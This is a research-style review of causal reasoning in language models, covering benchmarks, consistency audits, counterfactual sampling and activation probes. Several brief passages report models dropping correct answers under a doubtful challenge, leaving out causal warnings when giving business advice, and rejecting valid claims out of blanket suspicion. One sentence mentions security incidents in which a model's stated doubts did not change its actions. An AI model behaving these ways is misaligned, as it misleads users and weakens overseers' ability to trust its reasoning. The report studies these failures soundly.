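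Another experiment gives stronger evidence that a model's answers can depend on wording. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in every run, but almost never did so after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question, it was right only 8% of the time even with no words removed. A model that had calculated the answer should not be so sensitive to such small changes. However, GPT-5.2 apparently ran without reasoning in this experiment, and on questions of this type it scored 75% without reasoning and 99% with it.

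### Changing the names

Yu and Zhou's Caliper tests more directly whether models rely on familiar words. It replaces the names of variables, so that "smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2, and is meant to leave the rest of the question unchanged. Yu and Zhou tried both versions of 1,500 CLadder questions on five open-weight models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy on intervention questions fell from 61.8% with the original names to 54.2% with the replacements. It fell by 2.7 points on counterfactual questions and hardly changed on association questions. Nine larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, fell from 64.2% to 57.5% on the intervention questions.

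Among the smaller models, renaming reduced accuracy most on subjects on which the training text probably expresses a clear view, such as vaccines (21.3 points) and smoking (12.1 points). It did not reduce accuracy on stories that already used invented words. We would expect both results if the models were relying on familiar associations. But their accuracy on the invented-word stories was already close to chance, so renaming could not have lowered it much.

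Renaming also damaged some of the questions. In the printed version of the freckles question, X3 stands for freckles, but the final sentence asks about the chance of X2, which replaced the word "treatment". In the alarm question, "drinking coffee" became "X2 coffee", while "drink coffee" stayed as it was. Qwen2.5-14B answered both originals correctly and both renamed versions incorrectly. Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some renamed phrases are mildly ungrammatical, but argue that this can't be the main cause of the drop. The error in the freckles question is more serious than bad grammar, because the renamed version asks about treatment instead of freckles.

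Yu and Zhou repeated the experiment on two tests of everyday causal knowledge, but replaced every noun with a placeholder such as X1. The nine larger models fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS, which asks multiple-choice counterfactual questions, and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE. These larger drops are weak evidence against causal reasoning, because nobody can say what would have happened if X1 had fallen on X2 without knowing whether X1 and X2 are a glass and a stone floor or a sock and a bed.

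The models also had to answer immediately, because Yu and Zhou scored the first word of each CLadder answer. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, although about a fifth of its outputs were unusable. Five solved examples raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the renamed versions to 72.2%, above its 64.0% on the originals without examples. Caliper therefore shows a weakness in open-weight models released between 2024 and 2026 when they answer without reasoning, but it does not show the same weakness in GPT-5.5 or later models with reasoning.

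In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) investigated whether renaming deprives a model of information or makes it use the same information differently. Yu trained nine open-weight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the original and renamed versions of 1,500 CLadder questions. On 200 other questions, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 61.5% on the originals and 58.0% on the renamed versions to about 95% on both. The improvement carried over only partly to other tests. The gap between the two versions shrank from 27.0 to 19.7 points on CRASS but stayed at about 21 points on e-CARE.

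Yu also performed an interchange intervention on untrained models, copying part of the internal state from an original question into the processing of its renamed version. Qwen2.5-7B then repeated its answer to the original question in 97% of cases, compared with 68.5% when the copied state came from an unrelated question. The copied state therefore helps determine the answer. But because that state came from the original wording, the experiment cannot show that the model preserves the information when it processes the renamed question.

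Yu provides better evidence by training a probe to identify a story's subject from the model's internal state on the original questions. On renamed questions, the probe was right 48% of the time before the model's extra training and 69.5% afterwards. Yu concludes that information about the subject survives renaming, but that the model fails to use it properly without the extra training. Some of this information may survive because renaming leaves revealing words such as "coffee" in place.

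There may also have been little to correct on CLadder, since Yu found on larger samples that the untrained models' gaps were small, with confidence intervals that included zero. The rise to 95% could come from learning CLadder's shortcuts, because Clarke and colleagues obtained large improvements from a similar number of examples.

### Resisting a tempting association

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary prose rather than lists of probabilities. Each of the benchmark's 5,147 cases has a scenario and a causal claim for the model to judge. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball seem to score better, but they are also more experienced and train harder. A good response does not credit the ball and includes a question about how golfers of equal skill compare.

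The researchers measured how often models accept an association as proof of what an intervention would do. They used 1,360 cases in which the association is tempting but the causal claim is wrong:

| Model | Wrong claims accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5% |

These rates depend heavily on the prompt. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) report that Llama 3.3 70B accepted only 3.8% of the claims in a re-run on 1,101 cases with updated prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have had an advantage, because Geng and colleagues used it and GPT-4o to check the cases they developed the benchmark from.

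A model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score on this test. Geng and colleagues therefore also tested models on 100 cases that included valid claims. Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both rejected all the invalid claims, and they accepted 60% and 90% of the valid ones, respectively. So a low rate of accepting invalid claims can reflect general suspicion of causal claims rather than an ability to tell good evidence from bad.

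Some models also abandoned correct answers when challenged. On 304 cases about interventions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 96.7% to 27.3% after a challenge, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. An auditor who repeats a question in a doubtful tone may therefore get a different answer even though the facts haven't changed.

The counterfactual cases allow three answers: valid, invalid, or dependent on something the scenario leaves open. One case is whether the basketball team in Portland would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, who won six with Chicago. The recorded answer is that we can't tell, because the teammates, coaches and injuries would have been different. On 200 such cases, GPT-4 Turbo scored 71.5%, GPT-5.2 59.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 56.0%. GPT-5.2 often gave the third answer when Geng and colleagues thought the scenario settled the question.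 Unlike CLadder's questions, these cases have no formula to show who is right, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

### Puzzles from philosophy

Philosophers use neuron diagrams to test definitions of causation. Each neuron stands for an event, and its connections show which other events it brings about or prevents. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) turned 25 of these diagrams into text in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*. One reads roughly as follows: If C happens, D follows, and D brings about E. If A happens, B follows unless C has happened, and B would also bring about E. Both A and C happen. Does E happen, and what causes it?

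E happens, and its causes are C and D. The but-for test misses C, because without C, E would still have happened by the other route. One cause preempts another, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, but C blocks the other route at its first step, whereas Billy's rock arrived too late. Because the example uses letters, a model has no everyday associations to rely on.

In tests in 2023 and early 2024, GPT-3.5 identified the causes correctly in one of the 25 puzzles and GPT-4 in 13. In one puzzle that GPT-4 got wrong, E would happen unless F did. GPT-4 correctly worked out that F did not happen, but then concluded that E did not happen either. In February 2025, Vervoort and Nikolaev also tried o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They concluded that chatbots could already identify causes in cases that philosophers dispute.

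The test is small, and many of the diagrams come from a well-known 2013 book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, so models may have been trained on discussions of them. The answer key is also based on intuition, sometimes the researchers' own, although Vervoort and Nikolaev offer a definition of causation that yields the same answers.

### Open-ended what-ifs

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, a test that comes closer to the questions people ask. Its 220 questions cover science, history and society, such as what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. The model answers in its own words and isn't given a causal graph.

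Another model, GPT-5.4, breaks each answer into claims and the causal links between them, then checks whether the answer clearly states each link. It also grades the answer against a list of requirements for that question. The final score averages the two results. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 56.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 scored between 52 and 55. The ranking was the same when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers.

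The most common problem in weak answers was a missing or unsupported step between a cause and its supposed effect. It appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 60% to 70% of the other models' weak answers.

A score of 65 does not mean that a third of a model's causal claims were false. One answer about the pilots lost marks for not identifying an earlier historical change that would have made the policy possible and for not mentioning Soviet women pilots, though the question asked for neither. A false causal link can also pass the check if the answer states it clearly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the score measures whether an explanation is coherent and cannot establish whether it is true.

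### Repeating or calculating?

In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots" that repeat causal statements from their training text but cannot reason about causes. Chang and Geng support a similar view with a theoretical argument. When reasoning from association and reasoning about interventions give the same answer, neither predicting text nor being rewarded for correct answers can teach a model to use one rather than the other. But when the two give different answers, as they do for the drug records at the beginning of this report, rewarding correct answers does favour the right method.

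Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation for high CLadder scores is exposure to earlier CLadder questions. They point to CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning with similar phrasing. Every commercial model they tried on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored almost exactly what guessing would give, which is odd for models released years apart. If they could reason about counterfactuals, they should have done better. But the researchers asked for one-word answers, which may have contributed to the low scores. The models may also have interpreted the questions differently from the people who wrote the answer key. Reading the models' reasoning on the questions they got wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

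The CLadder results themselves suggest that recent models do more than use shortcuts. If they relied on the patterns that the random forest found, they should do well and badly on the same kinds of question as the forest does:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
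| Collider bias | 100.0% | 58.6% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

The collider questions have the simplest shortcut, yet two of the three models did poorly on them. On counterfactuals in which fixed rules determine every event, the random forest did no better than guessing, while the language models scored about 90%. The language models may have learned subtler patterns than the forest could. But reasoning also raised their overall scores by 9 to 15 points. A shortcut that only compares two numbers needs little reasoning, so this gain is easier to explain if the models were calculating. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably calculate many of their answers when they can reason first. The evidence for older models, and for models that have to answer at once, fits the parrot view better.

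A better test would keep the numbers the same and change the graph rather than delete it. In the drug records, survival is 74% with the drug and 32% without it, but if doctors prescribe according to blood pressure, the drug actually lowers survival. If the arrow between blood pressure and the drug is reversed, so that the drug raises blood pressure, and nothing else distorts the comparison, then the raw figures are correct and the drug raises survival.

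Researchers could settle the dispute for a particular model by testing it on many such pairs from a generator they kept private, as Clarke and colleagues recommend. They would first need to check that a random forest trained on similar pairs did no better than chance. If the model then got both versions right, even with invented names, it would be calculating from the graph. If it usually gave the same answer to both, it would not be using the graph.

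### When the question supplies the graph

A model could pass this test and still make bad causal assumptions of its own. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder provides the graph and all the numbers, so it measures how accurately a model calculates. It does not measure which graph the model would assume if none were supplied. The neuron puzzles have the same limitation because they state every rule. CausalT5k leaves more for the model to work out, but its scenarios still contain everything needed to judge the claim. WhatIfBench leaves the graph open, but its scoring does not establish whether the model's causal links are true.

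People who ask an AI system for advice rarely provide a causal graph. A hospital manager might paste in the drug records and ask whether the drug works, without mentioning how doctors decide who gets it. A model that scores 95% on CLadder might still compare 74% with 32% and recommend the drug to everyone.

To find out what the model assumes, an auditor could give it the same bare records and check whether its response includes a question about how doctors chose the treatment. If it recommends the drug without such a question, the auditor could add that doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and see whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendation changes, the model can use that fact but had been answering as if treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike.

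## Do a model's causal answers fit together, and does it use the causal graph it states?

An auditor often doesn't know the right answer to a causal question, so benchmarks with known answers are of limited help. The auditor can still check whether a system's answers are compatible with one another. If no structural causal model could produce them all, at least one must be wrong.

### A limit that every causal model obeys

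Suppose a language model gives these estimates for 100 patients, half of whom took a drug:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 40 | 10 |
| Did not take it | 20 | 30 |

Let *X* be 1 for patients who took the drug and *Y* be 1 for patients who recovered. Then P(*X* = 1, *Y* = 1) is 0.4 and P(*X* = 1, *Y* = 0) is 0.1. We ask the model how many would recover if everyone took the drug. Nothing would change for the 50 who took it anyway, so 40 of them would recover and 10 would not. Of the other 50, none, some or all might recover. The total is between 40 and 90, so P(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 1)) must lie between 0.4 and 0.9.

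An answer of 0.3 fits no structural causal model, whatever its graph and however many hidden factors it includes. It would mean that some patients who took the drug and recovered would not have recovered if they had taken the drug. Tian and Pearl give the general rule:

P(*X* = 1, *Y* = 1) ≤ P(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 1)) ≤ 1 − P(*X* = 1, *Y* = 0).

*Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding* (2023) proves that the lower limit applies when the drug would have cured none of the patients who did not take it, and the upper limit applies when it would have cured all of them.

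Further answers tighten the limits. Suppose another of the model's answers is that the drug never prevents a recovery. The 20 patients who recovered without it would then have recovered with it too, so at least 60 would recover if everyone took it. An answer of 0.5, which was possible before, would now contradict the model's other answers.

The same counting can test claims about responsibility. Suppose the model estimates that 30 patients would recover if nobody took the drug. The 20 who recovered without it are among them, which leaves 10 from the group that took it. So at most 10 of the 40 patients who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway, and at least 30 of them, or 75%, needed the drug to recover. If the model attributes only half of those 40 recoveries to the drug, its two answers are inconsistent.

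These limits cannot be used to detect whether a model has confused seeing with doing, because the observed rate always falls within them. Among patients who took the drug, 80% recovered, which is between the limits of 40% and 90%. In the drug records from the start of this report, the limits on survival if everyone got the drug are 21.5% and 92.5%, so both the true figure of 25% and the misleading 74% fall within them.

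### Comparing an answer with what the other answers imply

An auditor who knows which factor distorts a comparison can run a sharper test. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current language models tables of battery tests. In one example, technicians chose slow or fast charging for 500 batteries, and the production line was the only factor that affected both their choice and how well the batteries lasted. Of the slow-charged batteries, 59.8% kept most of their capacity, but technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from the newer line, which lasted longer anyway.

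As with blood pressure in the drug records, weighting each line's success rate by its share of the batteries gives the effect of charging every battery slowly:

0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 ≈ 0.526.

This is called a back-door adjustment. Potash asked each model for the final figure and for all the pieces of the calculation, each in a separate conversation so that no answer could influence another. The final figure should match what the model's own pieces imply, even if the pieces are wrong.

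The models' direct answers matched the answers implied by their own component answers almost exactly in 68 of 70 comparisons. In the other two, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each gave the observed rate instead of the effect of an intervention, although all their component answers were correct. DeepSeek answered 0.6735 instead of the implied 0.605, and GLM answered 0.375 instead of 0.275. The sample covers only five tables, which contained all the numbers, so the result mainly shows that these models usually choose the right calculation when someone has told them what to adjust for.

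The models were less consistent when they had to infer a hidden fact. In one case, newspapers with different track records disagreed about whether a textile plant would close. The probability that the plant closes should equal the weighted average of its probability of closing if a certain newspaper is careful and if that newspaper is careless, where the weights are the probabilities that the newspaper is careful or careless. A causal model's answers must satisfy this rule, even though it is about probability rather than causation.

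On questions of this kind, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The gaps were several times larger for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Within every model, answers with large gaps were less accurate, so an auditor can use the gap to find unreliable answers without knowing the truth. But the auditor can't tell from the gap alone whether to distrust the direct answer or the implied figure. When the gap was large, the implied figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

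### Rephrasings and loops

Wording can also cause a gap. Potash asked some questions in three ways, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, and their gaps varied about equally with the wording. But on a given question, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while Gemini's tended to scatter around some other value. Averaging over several phrasings would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but less of Gemini's. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers to that wording were no more coherent.

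Auditors can also test agreement across phrasings on causal graphs. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević et al., 2023) did this by asking about every pair of variables in both directions, with five wordings of each question. A graph of 20 variables requires 1,900 questions.

A model's answers about separate pairs of variables may not fit together into a possible causal graph. If its answers are that *A* causes *B*, *B* causes *C* and *C* causes *A*, they form a loop. Most causal graphs don't allow loops, although some real systems contain feedback, as when price affects demand and demand affects price. *Causal Order* (2023) reports that two small models, Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B, each produced more than 10,000 loops when asked about pairs from a standard 20-variable network. Asking them to reason step by step cut this to 59 and 71 respectively, and asking about three variables at a time removed the loops.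 These totals exaggerate the number of errors because one wrong arrow can complete many loops. Both models are also now far behind the best.

Newer tools run such checks while constructing a graph. *CauTion* (2026) queries the model about each disputed arrow in two opposite framings, keeps the answer only if both agree, and has the model reverse or remove uncertain arrows that form a loop. These repairs make sense for someone who wants a usable graph, but an auditor should record the answers before any repair, because the repaired graph will look more coherent than the model's original answers were.

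### Changing a fact and changing it back

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes a fact in it and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. For example, a model might work out the cost of six pens at £2 each, then at £3 each, then at £2 again. The first and third answers should match, and an auditor can check this without knowing the correct answer.

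Lin and colleagues ran the test on six small open-weight models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On school arithmetic problems, most models were more accurate than consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorised answers. On problems about what short computer programs do, the models were generally more consistent than accurate. Accuracy and consistency were both low on competition mathematics.

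Some failures came from how the models wrote the questions. In one example, Phi-4 made the first change correctly but didn't reverse it correctly, so its third question differed from the original. A failed test can therefore reflect either poor editing or poor reasoning about the change.

The researchers also used the test as a filter, drawing new responses until the first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. Filtering usually made answers more accurate on arithmetic problems with an added condition or irrelevant detail. On altered programming problems, it helped the Llama models but made some other models do worse.

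Lin and colleagues argue that the third answer depends on getting the second one right, but they don't score the second answer. A model could say that six pens at £3 cost £50, change the price back to £2 and still pass. It could also copy its first answer, because all three steps normally appear in one continuous response. The researchers saw this risk when they rewarded models for consistency, and suggest running the steps separately, giving each step only the previous step's answer. Even then, the test would show only that a model can follow changes to a stated problem, not what it assumes about causes when a problem leaves them out.

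### Sixteen answers from one number

A model might contradict itself in small ways and still act on a fairly stable belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number could account for a model's answers about a case, using 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

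Each case had one unknown fact and 16 prompts. Three prompts asked how likely the fact was to be true, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Some decisions were equivalent for anyone who maximises the expected payoff. For example, acting if the probability is above one third is the same as accepting a bet that wins two points if the fact is true and loses one if it is false.

The researchers assumed that the model's belief about each case was a number *z* between 0 and 1, and that

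log-odds of choosing the action = α + β × (log-odds of *z*),

where β is positive. A higher *z* therefore always makes the action more likely. The values of α and β can vary between prompts but not between cases. After fitting them on some cases, the researchers took new cases, estimated *z* from some of the model's answers and predicted the others.

For the most capable models, they report reconstructing responses to the 16 prompts from one number per case, with an AUC above 0.90. AUC is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen "yes" higher than a randomly chosen "no", so guessing would give 0.5. The detailed results for highly capable models range from 0.8 to 0.95 on a version of this measure that also covers answers other than yes or no. Adding a second number per case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

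For the best models, the belief also predicted answers to new kinds of question. Predictions remained accurate when the researchers fitted the method to two areas and tested it on the third, or left out one way of presenting the decisions. A model's stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Weaker models were harder to predict, and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet.

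This is good evidence that capable models' statements and decisions about a single uncertain fact fit together, but it doesn't show what causal structure the models assume. Although the social science cases ask about the effect of an intervention, all 16 prompts for a case concern the same fact, so they cannot show how a model's beliefs about different interventions fit together. Suppose a model gives treated patients in the drug records a 74% chance of survival and bases every bet on that figure. That figure would predict its answers perfectly, whether the model assumed that the drug saved those patients or that they were more likely to survive anyway.

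To test causal beliefs in the same way, researchers would need to estimate a separate number for each intervention and check whether one causal model could produce all the numbers. They could start with Tian and Pearl's limits.

### Caution that depends on who is asking

The setting can change whether a model mentions a causal problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* describes six business scenarios in which a correlation doesn't establish a cause. In one, a firm's report-writing time fell by 40% after it adopted AI, but the firm had also improved its workflow. Four models received two versions of each scenario. One version asked them to examine the data academically in terms of causal relationships, and the other asked for advice on a management decision.

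A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another change that could explain the result. In the academic version, between 91.7% and 100% of each model's responses were cautious. In the advisory version, the range was 6.7% to 18.3%:

| Model | Academic version | Advisory version | After a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
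| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

For the last column, the researcher ran the advisory version again and, after each response, asked the model to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships". The models could evidently identify the problems, but rarely did so unless the prompt pointed them towards causation.

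Nearly all the cautious advice came from the workflow scenario, which asked how the company should judge the evidence. The other five scenarios assumed that the company would act and asked for a recommendation or a way to justify one. Only one of the 200 responses to those five was cautious.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the academic prompt explicitly asked about causal relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 also graded all the responses, including its own, although the researcher agreed with 90% of its grades in a blind check of 50. Leaving out a warning is also not the same as contradicting it. But an auditor who asks only academic questions could still wrongly conclude that a model is also careful about causation when it advises managers.

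### Swapping the graph

Coherent answers don't show how a model reached them. One way to investigate is to have the model write down a causal graph, replace it with a different one and see whether the answer changes. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*.

Each question gives a list of which variables are correlated and which are independent, followed by a causal claim. Several causal graphs usually fit the list, and the claim counts as true only if it holds in all of them. A CPDAG summarises these graphs in one diagram, with an arrow where the direction is the same in all of them and a plain line where it differs.

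For 192 questions, the researchers gave the model a correct diagram and the claim, but not the list of correlations. They then substituted another valid diagram that reversed the right answer. The model's answer followed the new diagram in 173 cases (90%). When they only rearranged the entries in the original diagram, the answer changed in two cases. The model was therefore responding to the diagram's content.

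This doesn't prove that an unprompted answer relies on a graph. The altered diagram was the model's only information about the variables, so it had little else to answer from. When Sun and colleagues also showed it the original list of correlations, only 28% of answers switched to match the altered diagram. The list contradicted the diagram, which was a good reason not to rely on the diagram. But the drop shows that a model that can read a graph may still answer from something else when other information is available. In an ordinary conversation, that might be a familiar association or a similar question from its training text.

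Stored knowledge can also interfere with a model's use of a stated causal link. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told models, for example, that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then asked whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored at least 90% when the stated link agreed with common knowledge, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when the link contradicted it. Some errors may reflect uncertainty about whether the question concerned the real world or the imaginary one. Sun and colleagues avoided conflicts with stored knowledge by using letters for the variables.

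### Making a model reason through a graph

If a model might answer without using its causal graph, developers can try to make it use one. Sun and colleagues split the task into two turns. In the first, the model fills in a form listing the variables, the connections between them and the direction of each arrow. In the second, the model receives the completed form and checks the claim against it.

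This raised Qwen3.5-27B's average F₁ score, which combines the share of true claims it found with the share of claims it called true that were true, from 77.5 to 86.5. The baseline model had already received detailed instructions for working out the graph. Writing the same analysis in ordinary prose lowered the score, so the improvement did not come simply from taking an extra turn.

Most of the remaining errors arose while the model was building the graph. It failed to produce a valid graph for between 19% and 23% of questions. On 128 questions, supplying correct graphs raised accuracy from 93.0% to 96.9%, and the whole gain came from six questions for which the model had produced no usable graph. A method similar to the graph method did much worse than prose on puzzles about family relationships, and the researchers have not tested the graph method on questions about interventions.

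Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, go further by letting a program calculate the answer from the graph. Their system handles questions such as whether more of one thing would lead to more or less of another, with no background text. It works in four stages:

1. A language model identifies the cause and the outcome in the question.
2. The model suggests effects of the cause, then effects of those effects, and keeps the ones most relevant to the outcome.
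3. The system finds chains from cause to outcome. For each link, the model estimates how likely it is that removing or reversing the first event would change the second. The program multiplies these estimates and drops weak chains.
4. The program adds up the evidence for "more" and for "less".

Suppose one chain has links with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, and implies that the outcome falls. Its weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If another chain implies a rise with weight 0.30, the graph's answer is "less". The program uses this answer when the evidence from the graph is strong enough. Otherwise, it uses the prediction the language model makes when given the chains.

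When the program decides, the answer depends on the graph by design, and an auditor can trace it link by link. The language model's answer may not depend on the graph, so the auditor needs to know which of the two decided. The same model may also suggest a false link and then confirm it. An audit of this system would reveal little about the model's answers in an ordinary chat, where it doesn't have to follow the graph.

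### Do the written reasons produce the answer?

Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not reveal the causal assumptions behind the answer. Sun and colleagues found that the model's answers agreed with its own valid diagrams 98.7% of the time. This is weak evidence that it used the diagrams, because a model could settle on an answer first and produce a diagram to match. They also mention recent work that questions whether free-form reasoning determines a model's answer, including studies that use probes to look for the answer before the reasoning starts.

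There is also evidence that the reasoning a model writes affects its answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then drew several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences in the written reasoning. Those differences arose only by chance, so the text must have affected the estimates. The experiment does not show which part of the text had the effect, or whether it was the reasons a reader would notice.

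The answer may also vary between models. In the 2026 security incidents, how the research model described its situation in its reasoning determined whether it stopped, whereas Claude Mythos 5's stated doubts about its target had little effect. An auditor therefore has to test a stated reason by changing it, and cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another.

### What would the model have said?

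Another test is to ask a model whether changing some detail would have changed its answer, then change the detail and check. This is simple if the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. But a language model's output is usually partly random, which makes it unclear what the model "would have said".

Suppose a model recommends approving a loan half the time, whether the applicant is a man or a woman, and it has just recommended approval for a man. Whether it would have done the same for a woman depends on how the computer uses randomness to choose a recommendation. If it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and approves either applicant when the number is below 0.5, the woman would certainly have been approved with the same number. If it instead approves men below 0.5 and women above it, the overall rates are the same, but the woman would certainly have been rejected.

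Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. dealt with this by specifying how chance affects the model's choice of words. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that their method adds a random amount to the model's score for each possible next token (a word or part of one) and picks the token with the highest total. To find what the model would have said to another prompt, they keep random amounts consistent with the original output and recalculate the scores. This always makes the token the model originally chose more likely than it would be with fresh random amounts.

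Beckers (2025) objects in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that this method builds in a preference for outputs close to the original. The preference can be useful, for example when comparing several models with fewer samples. But explaining an output often means looking for a small change in the prompt that would have made a large difference to the output, and the method makes such changes harder to find. It also requires access to the model's sampling process, which companies rarely give.

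Beckers proposes treating each choice of word as a matter of real chance. On this view, what happened after one prompt says nothing about how chance would have turned out after a different one. If the model gave output *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that it would have given *y*\* to a different prompt *x*\* is simply

P(*y*\* | *x*\*).

Anyone who can use the model can estimate this by running the new prompt many times and counting how often each output appears. In the loan example, the woman would have had a 50% chance of approval. Researchers who want outputs close to the original can add that requirement separately.

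The proposal is practical, but its figures are easy to misread. The applicant's sex has no effect on this model's approval rate, yet a 50% chance that the woman would have been rejected could be mistaken for discrimination. The auditor should also rerun the original prompt. If the man is rejected half the time too, the difference between two individual answers is due to chance. The same comparison can test a model's explanation of its own answer. If the explanation is that changing the applicant's sex would have changed the recommendation, the approval rates for the two prompts should differ.

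## How can probes and edits show which causal variables a network uses?

A system's answers and explanations may not reveal what it relied on to produce them. Researchers with access to the network's internals can look for a relevant variable there, change it and see whether the output changes.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers that update it. The individual numbers rarely have an obvious meaning. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the whole list.

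Suppose a network reads notes about patients, and we want to know whether its activations record who has high blood pressure. We run it on a thousand notes, save the activations from one layer and label each note's activations "high" or "normal". A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of "high". If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 1, the total would be 2 and the probability would be 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the probe usually gives the right label, and leaves the network unchanged. We then test the probe on new notes.

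### What a high score can mean

A probe can score well because the property is obvious from the text. If the notes contain the words "high blood pressure", a program that only counts words could find it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, which is the score a simple program gets from the input alone, and a ceiling, which is the best score anyone could get from the full input. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

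(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Earlier researchers used probes to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg found that a program using short runs of text from the conversations scored 92% to 98%, so we can learn almost nothing about the model from the probes' scores. The evidence that models represent whether a statement is true was stronger. Probes trained on statements comparing numbers scored 97% on statements about Spanish translations, where the text-based program did no better than chance.

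The probe may also have learned the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In a control task, researchers give words arbitrary labels, such as 3 for "cat" and 7 for "tree", and train the same kind of probe to predict them. The network cannot have learned labels invented after its training, so a high score shows that the probe can memorise them. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, note that on some tasks probes do about as well with random labels as with real ones. A probe that scores 95% on blood pressure and 93% on arbitrary labels is poor evidence about the network. Researchers usually respond by choosing a simpler probe that fails the control task but still predicts the real property.

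A probe that passes both checks still doesn't show that the network uses the property. The network might record blood pressure as a by-product of reading the notes and then predict survival from the treatment alone. Testing whether the network uses blood pressure requires changing its activations.

### The Othello networks

The best-known experiments of this kind, which Richens and Everitt discuss, use the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips them to the other colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million random games, written only as lists of moves such as "E3". The network received neither the rules nor any depiction of the board, but in new games its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the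 time. Another network, whose training data excluded all games with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorising games cannot explain the result.

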